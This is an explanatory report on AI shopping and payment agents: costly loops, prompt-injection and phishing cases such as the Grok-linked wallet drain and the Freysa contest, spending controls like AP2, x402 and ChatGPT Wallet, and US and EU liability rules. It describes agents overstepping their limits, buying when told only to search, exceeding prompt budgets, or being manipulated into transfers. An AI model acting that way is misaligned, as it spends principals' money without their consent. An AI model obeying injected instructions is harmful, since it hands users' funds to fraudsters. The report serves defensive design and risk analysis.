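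According to InfoQ, AWS's budget alerts rely on billing data that can lag by up to 24 hours. This delay made the repetition expensive. A person who clicks the same button twice will probably notice before the third click, but an agent in a loop can keep repeating an action all night.

InfoQ compares this with a $14,000 bill that a three-person agency received for a single day. The warning came late in both cases, but they have little else in common. Thieves stole access keys and used them to run Claude models on AWS at the agency's expense. The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot that should have cost under $100, and the chatbot didn't cause the bill. AWS documentation from before August 2026 shows that its alerts for unusual spending didn't cover Claude or other outside models on its Bedrock service. AWS (2026) extended the alerts to those models on 19 August.

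Running an agent also costs money. AI companies usually charge by the token, meaning a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, not a payment token. The research firm Gartner estimates that an agent can need five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Fortune's main example is an executive named Jenkins, whose weekend with AI tools cost $1,000. The article also quotes a complaint that there is no way to get a refund.

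Large companies have also overspent on AI, in much larger amounts. Fortune relays reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, and that Amazon spent $500 million on AI in one month after giving staff access without usage caps. In a survey by WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, 68% of US companies said that at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. Most of this money probably paid for work that people had requested, so the overspending reflects poor budgeting more than agents' mistakes, although an agent that kept repeating a task would add to the bill.

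### Why reading a stranger's text is dangerous

A shopping agent has to read listings, reviews and messages from untrusted sources, and any of these may contain a prompt injection. If a conventional shop program stores "send $500 to Bob" as a product description, it will normally just display the text. A language model has to infer from context whether the sentence is information or an instruction. Developers train models to make this distinction, but they can't guarantee that a model will get it right every time.

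An agent with a saved card may send money to a fraudster if it is deceived, whereas a chatbot without payment access would only give its user a bad answer. The fraudster doesn't need to steal the card number, because the agent has the customer's permission to use it. Donald Kossmann of Chargebacks911, which helps merchants with payment disputes, said in Help Net Security's *As AI agents start making purchases, security teams must rethink risk* that a manipulated purchase can still look fully authorised. His company would profit from a rise in disputes, but his point holds for any check that confirms only that the customer let the agent pay.

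Fraudsters can also use older tricks such as phishing. Bretton Auerbach, the founder of a New York technology start-up, told CBS News that a phishing page could get an agent to hand over a card number by asking for it. An agent may give too little weight to clues that might make a person suspicious, such as a misspelled web address or an odd design.

How often such attacks work depends heavily on the model. In Microsoft's simulated market, they often worked on GPT-4o but hardly ever on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

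In May 2026 somebody used the same kind of attack to steal money. Bankr lets people manage cryptocurrency by posting on X, and it automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. One of those accounts belonged to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers strangers in public. Nobody at xAI managed the wallet, according to Bankr's founder, so Grok's posts could move the money in it.

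An attacker first got the transfer functions switched on for a crypto wallet linked to Grok, then sent Grok a message that led it to post a transfer order. Bankr carried out the order and sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000 at the time, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value at $150,000 to $200,000, but it is an AI-generated summary and adds little independent support.

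Both Grok and Bankr contributed to the failure. A chatbot that answers anyone who writes to it will sometimes post what a stranger wants, and Bankr treated Grok's posts as a customer's orders. An earlier version of Bankr's software ignored Grok for this reason, but the developers lost that protection when they rewrote the program. They have since restored it.

About 80% of the money was returned. A group called the DRB Task Force says the attacker offered to return it only after the token's community had identified him. The rest is still in dispute.

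### One success in 482 attempts

The Freysa contest of November 2024 shows how a determined crowd can defeat an agent that almost always refuses. Players paid to send the agent messages and tried to persuade it to release a prize pool. The first message cost $10 and each later one cost 0.78% more, up to a cap of $4,500, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. Most of the fees went into the pool. The 482nd message, which cost about $420 by that formula, misled the agent about what its payment function did, and the sender won $47,316.05.

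An agent that resists 481 messages out of 482 has a success rate of 99.8%, which would look excellent in a safety test. But suppose each message has an independent chance of 1 in 482 of working. The chance that at least one of 482 messages works is then

1 − (481/482)⁴⁸² ≈ 0.63.

People learn from earlier failures, so real attempts aren't independent and the true risk may be higher. Freysa also charged more for each new attempt, whereas a fraudster can post one listing that thousands of agents will read. If the listing fools one agent in 500 and 10,000 agents read it, about 20 will pay.

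Nobody in the contest was cheated, since the players knew the rules and the organisers intended the prize to be winnable. The agent dates from 2024, and newer models are probably harder to fool in this way. But even a small chance of fooling an agent adds up if strangers can approach it as often as they like.

### A theft that may not have involved an agent

Some reported losses are hard to classify because the people involved disagree about the cause. Jason Weitzman, a former information security director in California, found hundreds of euros in fraudulent gift-card purchases. He blamed a third-party add-on for Claude, which he believes read payment details stored on his computer. Anthropic found no evidence of a breach of Claude and said someone had compromised his device, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Says His Bank Account Was Hacked Via Claude Add-On* (2026). Either explanation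 fits the published facts, and if Anthropic is right, no agent made a mistake.

His bank, Chase, refused his claim, citing transaction records connected with Claude and activity from his usual internet address as evidence that he had authorised the charges. This is a problem for anyone whose agent runs on their own computer, because a mistaken payment by the agent would come from the same address as one they wanted. Anthropic refunded Weitzman after a television station asked about the case.

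Money was recovered in three of the cases described here, but never through an ordinary card dispute. AWS negotiated, the thief who took tokens from Grok's wallet returned most of them, and Anthropic paid after the press became involved. Someone with a smaller loss and no press attention might have recovered less.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

The published cases can't show how often agents misspend money, because they give neither the total number of purchases agents made nor the number that went wrong. They are also far from a random sample. The eggs became news because Operator bought them for a newspaper columnist, and Lobstar Wilde's mistake became news because the agent already had thousands of followers. A shopper whose agent buys shoes in the wrong size will probably return them without publicizing the mistake.

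It's also hard to decide what counts as a failure. ForkLog mentions that Kevin Xu, the head of Alpha AI, gave an agent a portfolio to turn into $1 million and that the agent lost everything. That loss doesn't necessarily mean the agent malfunctioned, because people also make bad investments.

Card dispute figures would miss many of agents' unwanted purchases. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) in June said that if his agent mistakenly bought a blazer from Gap, he would probably complain to Gap and expect a refund. If Gap refunded him, his bank would have no dispute to count. The figures would also include disputes that wrongly blame the agent. In *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, an analysis from the research firm Juniper, Greenwood warns that unclear responsibility for agents' purchases leaves room for friendly fraud, in which a customer disputes a legitimate purchase.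 For example, a shopper who regrets buying an expensive coat could claim that the agent misunderstood.

So far, banks have mostly published warnings rather than figures for losses. The six banks' statement of September 2026 warned about agents that exceed their instructions or type card details directly into websites, but ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* gives no figures for money lost. In late October, Axios reported that US banks had detected AI agents inside customers' accounts, according to The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026). Many had used valid login details, apparently with the customer's consent, while others seemed to have had no permission. The investor David Sacks responded that most of these cases were customers sharing their passwords with agents, not cyberattacks. Either way, an agent's presence in an account does not show that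 money was lost.

Products that identify payments made by agents may provide better figures. ChatGPT Wallet gives the agent its own card number, so card networks could in principle count these purchases and the share that customers dispute. American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by agents' errors, according to CBS News, and will presumably have to record the claims it pays. Neither source would cover purchases an agent makes with a card already saved on a shop's website, as Operator did when it bought the eggs.

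## Which technical controls limit what an agent can spend?

Several of the real losses would have been smaller if the agent had had access to less money. Lobstar Wilde could send 52 million tokens in one transfer, and the agent that scanned DN42 had full access to a cloud account. Payment companies now offer controls that limit how much an agent can spend, where and for how long. These controls can cap a loss fairly reliably, but they are much worse at making sure the agent buys the right thing.

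### A budget in the prompt is only a request

A principal can write "never spend more than $50" in an agent's instructions. The model reads that sentence along with product pages, messages and its own earlier text. It usually follows the limit, but nothing forces it to. Every model in the simulated negotiations by Zhu and colleagues sometimes exceeded the budget in its prompt.

With a hard limit, the program around the model checks the payment against a stored maximum before it contacts the payment processor. If the limit is $50 and the order comes to $50.01, the program refuses the payment. A seller who persuades the model to spend more than the limit still can't get the payment through, because the model takes no part in the check.

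This protection covers only payments that go through that program. OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler with a card he had saved at Instacart, so a limit in OpenAI's own payment software wouldn't have applied. Such a limit also wouldn't stop an agent from agreeing to a speaking fee by email or giving away store credit.

The limit also has to apply to the full charge. A $20 limit on the price of the goods would have let Fowler's $31.43 order through, because the eggs cost only $13.19.

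### How much can an agent lose with a $50 limit?

A limit on each purchase does little to contain losses if the agent can keep buying. Suppose an agent can spend up to $50 at a time and make ten purchases a day. In 30 days it could spend

$50 × 10 × 30 = $15,000.

If the principal adds a cap of $200 a month, the agent can spend at most $200 that month. In general, the maximum is the smallest of three amounts: the per-purchase limit times the number of purchases allowed, the cap for the whole period, and the money the agent can access.

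| Limits on the agent | Most it could spend in 30 days |
|---|---|
| $50 per purchase, any number of purchases | Whatever the card or account allows |
| $50 per purchase, ten purchases a day | $15,000 |
| The same, plus $200 in any 30 days | $200 |
| A prepaid balance of $100 with no top-ups | $100 |

If a $200 monthly cap resets on the first of each month, an agent could spend $200 on 31 March and another $200 on 1 April. A cap that always counts spending over the previous 30 days avoids this.

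A badly written program can also approve more spending than the cap allows. If an agent with $200 left submits two $150 orders at the same moment, the program may check each order against the full $200 and approve both. To prevent this, the program has to set the money aside as soon as it approves an order. A spending alert is no substitute for a cap because it can arrive too late. The alerts on the DN42 owner's cloud account, for example, relied on billing data that could be a day old.

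Even a well-built spending cap limits only the size of a mistake, so an agent allowed $200 a month can still spend all of it on items the user doesn't need.

### ChatGPT Wallet asks before each order

Suppose the woman who asked for wireless headphones under $150 wants an over-ear pair, and her agent finds one for $139.

In ChatGPT Wallet, the user saves a card once. When the agent is ready to pay, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. The card network issues a payment token only after the user approves the order with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. Each approval creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy, The Paypers reports.

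The agent has no payment token to spend until the user approves the purchase. If it treats a request to search as an order to buy, as Operator did, the purchase stops at the approval screen. Operator's safeguard apparently depended on the model's judgment instead.

The fingerprint shows that she was present, but not that she read the order. If the agent has picked earbuds by mistake and she checks only the price, she will approve the wrong product.

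The token keeps her real card number out of the shop's records, which may leak. But neither Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) nor The Paypers mentions whether the token works only for the approved shop and total. If a malicious page redirected the agent just after she had approved the headphones, a token that worked anywhere could pay for something else.

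Her approval doesn't guarantee an order either. As Help Net Security points out, the shop's fraud software may still decline the purchase.

### AP2 checks signed limits when the buyer is away

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules that companies can build into their agents, shops and payment systems. More than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, supported it when Google announced it in September 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its sign-in standards, now hosts further work on AP2.

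AP2 relies on digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to produce a code for a particular text, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the text. If someone changes the text afterwards, the check fails.

When Google launched AP2, it described separate mandates for the buyer's intent, the cart and the payment. The current version, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for what the agent buys and a payment mandate for how it pays. Either mandate can be closed, which means it describes a single finished order. Either can also be open, with limits the buyer sets in advance so that the agent can make a purchase while the buyer is away.

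1. The agent drafts open mandates that list acceptable products, two shops and a maximum of $150.
2. An approval screen shows her these limits. She confirms them with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them.
3. The agent finds a pair for $139, and the shop signs the basket.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key, which the open mandates name.
5. The company that holds her payment details checks the price and shop against her limits, then issues a payment token.
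6. The shop checks the basket against her list of products and takes the payment.

If she is there to approve the basket herself, she signs the closed mandates directly and nobody needs the open ones.

Both closed mandates contain a hash of the basket, a short code computed from its contents. The agent can't use her approval of the headphones to pay for a television, because the codes wouldn't match. UCP, a related standard for online checkouts, requires the checkout mandate to include the shop's signature as well, so the shop can't easily deny having offered the headphones at $139.

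AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a possible attacker. It requires ordinary code to run the approval screen and every check. If a malicious listing persuades the agent to pay $400, the payment fails the check, but an order for a bad pair of headphones at $149 can still go through if that pair is on the buyer's list.

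The agent has to turn her words into that list of products, because the standard rules for a checkout mandate can specify shops and product codes but not a description like "over-ear". If the agent includes a pair of earbuds by mistake and she signs without noticing, every later check will pass, since the checks rely on the list she signed rather than her original request.

Developers can add new kinds of rules, but a shop that doesn't recognise a rule has to treat it as failed. If a shop is unsure whether it can meet the buyer's request, it can also ask her to come back and confirm. These cautious provisions will probably bring her back quite often if her request is vague.

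The product rules require the basket to match the list exactly, so an agent with a mandate for one pair of headphones can't add a carrying case.

AP2 also separates the two limits in the arithmetic above. One rule sets the range for a single payment, another sets a total budget for repeated payments, and a third sets how often the agent may pay, such as monthly for up to 12 payments. The budget works only if someone keeps a running total.

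Under AP2, an agent without permission for repeated payments must not reuse an open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. The agent's own software has to follow this rule. Payment companies may also reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to, so protection against duplicates depends partly on how well the developer built the agent.

Persuasion can't change a hard spending limit, but a programmer can still get it wrong. AP2 defines the payment range in cents, and a sample mandate sets a maximum of 20000 ($200) for a pair of $199 shoes. A shorter example on the same subject gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that read the 20000 as dollars would allow a $20,000 purchase.

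When a buyer disputes an order, the signed mandates and receipts show what she and each company saw. These records may be useful evidence, though their legal effect is a separate question.

### Paying from a prepaid stablecoin balance

x402 is an open protocol for paying over the web, usually with stablecoins. Its name comes from 402, a code that a web server can send to indicate "payment required". It covers only the payment, so the shop handles the address, delivery and returns separately.

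Suppose the woman puts $160 in stablecoins into a wallet that her agent can use. The agent asks to order the headphones, and the shop's server replies with the price and the account to pay. The wallet's software signs a transfer of $139 to that account. The agent resends its request with the signed transfer attached, and the shop has the transfer checked and recorded on a blockchain before it confirms the order.

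The shop can't change the amount or the recipient, because the signature covers both. But as with other stablecoin payments, the buyer can't ask for a chargeback if the headphones never arrive.

The main protection is the wallet's balance, which caps her loss at $160 if nothing is added. Automatic top-ups would remove that cap, and deposits from other people could too. Strangers had added tokens to Lobstar Wilde's wallet, and the agent had no record of those tokens when it gave them away.

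MoonPay's PayBox, which uses x402, also lets users limit it to purchases under $100 or have it notify them before each purchase, Fortune reported in July. A $100 limit would block the headphones. The cap is a hard limit only if the agent can't reach the wallet's key without going through the software that checks the amount.

AP2 and x402 can also work together. AP2's developers publish sample code for an agent that buys under a signed mandate while its owner is away, paying through x402. The mandate limits what the agent can buy, but the payment remains as hard to reverse as any other stablecoin transfer.

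The next table compares the three designs when the buyer's AP2 mandate lists products and two shops, and the x402 wallet holds $160 and has no other limits.

| Problem | ChatGPT Wallet | AP2, buyer away | Prepaid x402 wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks earbuds at $139 | She can refuse the order | The order fails unless the earbuds are on her list | The payment goes through |
| The headphones cost $189 | She can refuse the order | The payment check fails | The balance is too small |
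| The agent orders the headphones twice | She sees a second request | The agent's software should block the second order | The balance is too small for both |
| A fake shop offers them for $90 | She may spot the fraud | The order fails because the shop isn't on her list | The payment goes through, and no bank can reverse it |
| A thief steals the payment details | The thief gets a token, not her card number | The token is good for only one order | A thief with the key can empty the wallet |

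ChatGPT Wallet depends most on the buyer's attention, and AP2 depends most on how well the agent and the buyer wrote the limits. The x402 wallet lets the agent make most of the choices but puts the least money at risk. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a $5 purchase, since writing a careful mandate could take more time than the purchase justifies.

### Tokens for one shop, and proof of which agent is paying

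OpenAI and Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside a chat. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT sends an order to the shop, which accepts or declines it and charges the customer through its usual payment provider. Stripe issues a Shared Payment Token that works only for one merchant and one basket total. Someone who steals a token issued for $139 headphones can't spend it at another shop or on a $900 laptop.

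The token doesn't help if the basket is wrong. Earbuds at $139 from the same shop would pass the same check. Instant Checkout left users to catch that mistake, since they had to confirm each step, according to The Mobile Indian's *OpenAI Announces Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, Parental Controls Also Debut*.

These details date from 2025. OpenAI has since dropped Instant Checkout, but the protocol is separate from that feature, and other companies can use it.

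Shops often can't tell a customer's agent from a bot that tests stolen cards, a separate problem that Visa and Mastercard address. With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests to a website, and the site checks the signature against a key the agent's provider has published. OpenAI asks shops to recognise these signatures from its agents.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same method. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an unsigned online guide, Visa's protocol proves which agent is making a request, while AP2 also records what the buyer authorised. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and ties payment tokens to them. If one agent misbehaves, a bank can block its token without replacing the customer's card.

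Mastercard has also announced that agents will be able to buy services for businesses. In Fortune's example, a coffee shop lets an agent buy web and advertising services for a launch. A token that worked only for those suppliers would stop the agent from spending the advertising budget elsewhere, but it wouldn't stop the agent from buying bad advertisements from them.

Knowing which agent is paying doesn't show that its order is sensible. When an attacker manipulated Grok into emptying the wallet linked to it, the transfer order came from Grok's own account, so even a perfect identity check would have let it through. A list of approved recipients or a cap on each transfer would have protected the wallet better.

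Shops can also use identification to turn agents away. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Even if a customer has set careful limits, her agent may not be able to spend anything at the shops she uses most.

### Should a person approve every purchase?

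Fortune reported in June that Visa expects people to approve most of their agents' purchases at first. Approval is simple and doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent might do wrong. But a shopper who has to examine every order still does much of the work she wanted to delegate.

Some purchases can't wait for the buyer's approval. AP2's examples include buying shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they become available. If the agent has to ask the buyer first and she is asleep, the tickets may be gone by morning.

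The best argument for requiring the principal's approval is that the principal knows things nobody wrote down. In Project Deal, an agent bought a snowboard that duplicated one its principal already had. The principal would have rejected the purchase, but a spending cap, a list of approved sellers or a signed mandate for that type of snowboard would all have allowed it.

A rough calculation shows when checking an agent's orders is worthwhile. Suppose the agent gets one order in 50 wrong, each order costs $30, a wrong order is a total loss and each check takes 30 seconds. A buyer who checks every order would spend 25 minutes to avoid one $30 loss, which saves her $72 per hour of checking. If she catches only half of the mistakes, she saves $36 an hour, and less if shops accept returns. For $300 orders, the savings are ten times as large.

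So approval seems worthwhile for a laptop but doubtful for paper towels, unless the agent makes many more mistakes than this. It is also more useful when a mistake is hard to undo, as when the payment is in stablecoins.

There seems to be no published study of how carefully people read an agent's order before they approve it. The closest evidence comes from other approval screens. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied Android phones, which at the time listed an app's permissions before installing it. They found that 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and 3% of those in an online survey correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

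Shoppers will probably do better than that, because a price and a product name are easier to understand than a list of permissions, and people have a reason to look when their money is at stake. But they are unlikely to check a routine request, such as one for paper towels, as carefully after seeing hundreds like it.

This weakens the argument that a long record of approvals justifies letting the agent buy without asking. Visa's Jack Forestell imagined an agent that, after a thousand approved purchases, offers to stop asking. Those approvals are good evidence of the agent's reliability only if the user read the orders. Returns and complaints would be more informative, as would tests of the agent before anyone raises its limits.

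An approval screen could also make mistakes easier to catch by showing the user's original request beside the order, so that "over-ear" appears next to "earbuds". *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* points out that a shopper who sees only one acceptable product may approve it at a bad price, so listing two cheaper alternatives would also help. The product details should come from the shop, as they do under AP2, because an agent that mistakes earbuds for headphones may describe them that way on the screen.

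Approval and standing mandates can be combined. A principal might let the agent make purchases of household goods for up to $30 each from shops she has used before, with a cap of $150 a month, and require approval for everything else. The monthly cap is needed because the agent could otherwise spend $300 without approval by making ten purchases of $30.

For groceries, she could approve one basket a week instead of every item. With fewer requests to review, she might read each one more carefully, and she would be more likely to notice two boxes of the same cereal in a single list.

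### Lists of shops, reservations and time to cancel

An allowed-merchant list restricts an agent to named shops. It works well against fake shops and thieves, because a prompt injection can't add a shop to a list that sits outside the model. But it excludes honest shops the principal has never heard of, one of which may have the best price. A list also protects less if it includes a marketplace such as Etsy or eBay, because that one entry allows thousands of sellers.

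Reserving items protects against overcommitment, which caused most bad sales in BazaarBench under ordinary instructions. When a shop reserves an item, the buyer also has time to read the order without losing the item or seeing its price change. AP2 offers something similar, because a shop that signs a basket indicates that it will fulfil the order.

Reservations need a time limit. An agent can compare 50 shops at once, and if it reserves headphones at all of them but buys only one pair, the other 49 shops are holding stock it won't buy. Shops could charge a small deposit or release the item after ten minutes.

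A cooling-off period gives the principal time to cancel after the agent has placed an order. It suits card payments because the shop could wait a few hours before claiming the payment and shipping the goods. This would help with duplicate orders and the snowboard, but much less with hot food, concert tickets or stablecoin transfers, where the goods or money may be gone within minutes.

The principal also has to find out about an order in time to cancel it. A two-hour cooling-off period would not have helped the DN42 agent's owner, who learned of the cloud bill a day later. An immediate notification for each purchase costs almost nothing and makes any cancellation option more useful.

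Revocation, which withdraws all of an agent's authority, is the control people are most likely to need urgently. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using an access token the user approved weeks earlier. The shop sees only that the token is valid, because the instruction not to buy never leaves the agent's provider.

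Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the limits might be that the agent can search for 15 minutes, can't buy anything and can't pass its authority to another agent. A similar problem could arise under AP2 if an old standing mandate for clothes were still valid, because telling the agent not to buy wouldn't cancel the mandate.

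To reduce this risk, AP2 recommends giving each mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour. It also recommends that agents give users a way to manage their active mandates, but it leaves open much of how that would work, including how to manage mandates that the user approved through another company's app. If a user cancels a mandate in her agent's app but the cancellation doesn't reach the company that checks the payment, the agent may still be able to spend.

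Revoking an agent's access is even harder with a prepaid wallet. If the agent has a copy of the key, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the agent or a thief spends it. Revocation also doesn't reverse payments that have already gone through. An agent can place dozens of orders while its owner looks for the setting that revokes access, so the amount she loses still depends on the spending cap she set beforehand.

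## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing?

A spending cap does not protect a principal whose agent stays within budget but buys the wrong thing. Suppose a woman gives her agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday for the weekend of 12 June, and it pays $1,800 for non-refundable flights on the weekend of 5 June. She had allowed it to buy flights, and the airline will provide the seats, so the purchase is authorised but unwanted. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, uses a similar case to argue that payment systems can check an agent's permission to spend but not its judgment.

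She could try to recover the money from her bank, the airline or the company that supplied the agent. US law gives her little recourse against the bank or the airline, and the law on claims against that company is unsettled.

### If she paid from her bank account

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, whose detailed rules are in Regulation E, covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. It limits a customer's loss when a transfer is unauthorised, which means that someone else started it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. For example, if a thief uses her lost card and she reports the loss within two business days of noticing it, she loses at most $50.

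Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer has given her card, code or other means of access. She is liable for that person's transfers until she tells the bank that they are no longer allowed. The official commentary applies this rule even when the person exceeds the authority she gave. If she lends her debit card to her brother for $50 of groceries and he spends $500, she bears the whole $500.

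The customer might argue that the exception doesn't cover an AI agent because it isn't a person, but that probably wouldn't help her. If the agent is only a tool, she made the transfer herself, so it was authorised. If the law instead treats the provider as the person who paid, the exception applies because she gave the provider access. According to a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq, her dispute with the bank is largely settled in the bank's favour.

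Fraud could change the result. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access through fraud, so she would have a good claim if a thief used a phishing page to get her card number from the agent and then paid with it. Her claim is weaker if a prompt injection led the agent itself to pay, because the payment came from software she had given access to. Wagner and Mushahwar, two lawyers who advise companies on payments, point out that a misread instruction, a hijacked agent and a criminal's agent posing as hers may be hard to tell apart early in a dispute.

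### If she paid by credit card

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct gives an outsider good reason to think that they may act for her. A cardholder who lets an agent buy a flight with her card arguably gives the airline reason to think the agent may book any date.

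A credit card also lets her dispute a billing error, which includes a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. She has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to write to the card issuer. But Regulation Z refers to acceptance by the consumer "or the consumer's designee", and the airline would say that the agent was her designee. It would also say that it will fly her on 5 June, as agreed. She would have a strong claim if the agent had ordered seats for 12 June and the airline had issued tickets for the 5th.

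Regulation Z also lets cardholders raise with the card issuer some claims they have against a merchant. The claim must be valid, and here the airline did nothing wrong.

She may get her money back anyway. According to Mondaq's analysis, customers who just dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to describe the problem as a failure of acceptance or delivery. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, and a merchant with too many chargebacks can lose its ability to take cards. Large merchants can make agent platforms cover such losses by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. A card company can also choose to protect customers more than the law requires, as American Express has promised to do when agents make errors.

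### If a business made the payment

Suppose a small firm's AI agent wires $1,800 to a tour operator for the wrong weekend. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs most business transfers. Under Article 4A, a payment order binds the firm if the firm authorised it or if ordinary agency law makes the firm responsible for it.

A firm generally bears the loss from a payment order, even one that nobody authorised, if it and its bank agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The firm can avoid the loss by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or anyone who got access through a source it controlled. That will be difficult if the firm's own AI agent sent the order using the firm's credentials.

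Article 4A does cover some mistakes. If the firm and the bank had agreed on a check for duplicate payments and the bank failed to run it, the bank may have to bear the cost of a duplicate. But the payment order here contained no mistake, because it sent the intended amount, $1,800, to the intended recipient, the tour operator.

### Does she have to honour the booking?

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, is in force in every U.S. state except New York, which has its own statute. Under section 14, programs acting for two parties can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. A traveler whose agent books the wrong dates therefore can't escape the booking by saying that she never saw them.

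Section 10 lets an individual undo some errors made while dealing with another party's program. It would help a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct the number. To undo the order, she must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them.

This rule fits the flights poorly, because her agent made the error rather than she herself, and the airline's checkout almost certainly displayed the dates before payment. Her agent had a chance to notice the mistake on that page, but she never saw it. Section 10 leaves other errors to the general law of mistake, which rarely releases a party from a contract because of its own error unless the other side knew or should have known about it. A booking for 5 June would not have looked wrong to the airline.

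She would have a better case if the airline's software had misled her agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false information its website chatbot gave about bereavement fares, rejecting the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In Wagman's example, the airline's agent makes a counteroffer that quietly removes the checked bags. If that offer was misleading, she might have a claim against the airline for the cost of the bags, though still not for the wrong weekend.

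Her most useful protection may be a US Department of Transportation rule that requires airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to allow free cancellation within 24 hours of booking, if the flight is at least a week away. Most airlines allow the cancellation, even on non-refundable tickets. If her agent notifies her at once, she can probably cancel and lose nothing. The rule doesn't bind online travel agencies, so she may not have this protection if her agent books through one.

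### Can she recover from the agent's provider?

According to Mondaq's analysis, the main legal risk lies between the user and the agent's provider. No statute directly addresses disputes between them, so a court would apply contract law and other general principles to the facts, such as what the user wrote, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist.

If she wrote "12 June", the evidence clearly points to an error by the agent. If she wrote "next weekend" on a Wednesday, some people would read that as the coming weekend and others as the one after. She might also have given no date but let the agent read her calendar, which showed a school event on 5 June. A person would probably have noticed the clash, but it is less clear that the provider promised its software would.

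Requests always leave something out. Mondaq describes a connecting flight that meets every condition the user stated but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The user could argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable. The provider could reply that it can't guarantee conditions nobody mentioned.

Even if she has good evidence, her contract with the provider may limit what she can recover. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card dispute rights, but neither provision covers a wrong order that the merchant delivers correctly. Consumer software terms also commonly disclaim accuracy and limit damages. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce unfair terms, but few people would hire a lawyer to challenge them over a $1,800 loss.

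### The same holiday in Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the payer disputes a payment, the bank must prove that the payer authorised it, and a record that someone used the payer's card may not be enough.

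This helps the customer more after a theft than after the agent misreads her request. If the agent booked a flight for the wrong date, the bank would probably still win, because she agreed to let the agent pay airlines and consent concerns the payment, not the flight date.

European rules make it harder for an agent to pay alone. For most online payments, the payer must prove her identity in two ways, such as with her phone and a fingerprint, and her approval must be linked to a particular amount and payee. Providers can ask her to approve each purchase, or to approve a series of later charges by a merchant. If she agreed to those later charges without an exact amount, she has eight weeks to reclaim one that was higher than she could reasonably have expected. An $1,800 charge for flights wouldn't qualify if her budget was $5,000.

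Consumers in the EU and the UK can also withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though the right doesn't cover most holiday bookings.

| Purchase | US | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | Usually 24 hours, if booked with the airline at least a week ahead | No general right to withdraw |
| Hotel room for fixed dates | Depends on the hotel's terms | No general right to withdraw |
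| Headphones | Depends on the shop's terms | 14 days after delivery |

A European whose agent bought earbuds instead of headphones could generally send them back, though she might have to pay the return postage. This is a simple remedy for many authorised but unwanted purchases, because she doesn't have to prove what she asked the agent to buy. Since June 2026, EU law has also required online sellers to put a withdrawal function on their websites.

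The EU's 2015 package travel directive may give holiday buyers more protection. A trader that agrees to arrange the booking of a package is liable for errors made during the booking process, unless the traveller caused them. If the agent's provider counts as such a trader, it might have to pay when the agent books the wrong weekend. The provider would presumably argue that it supplies software and doesn't sell holidays. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a mistaken purchase.

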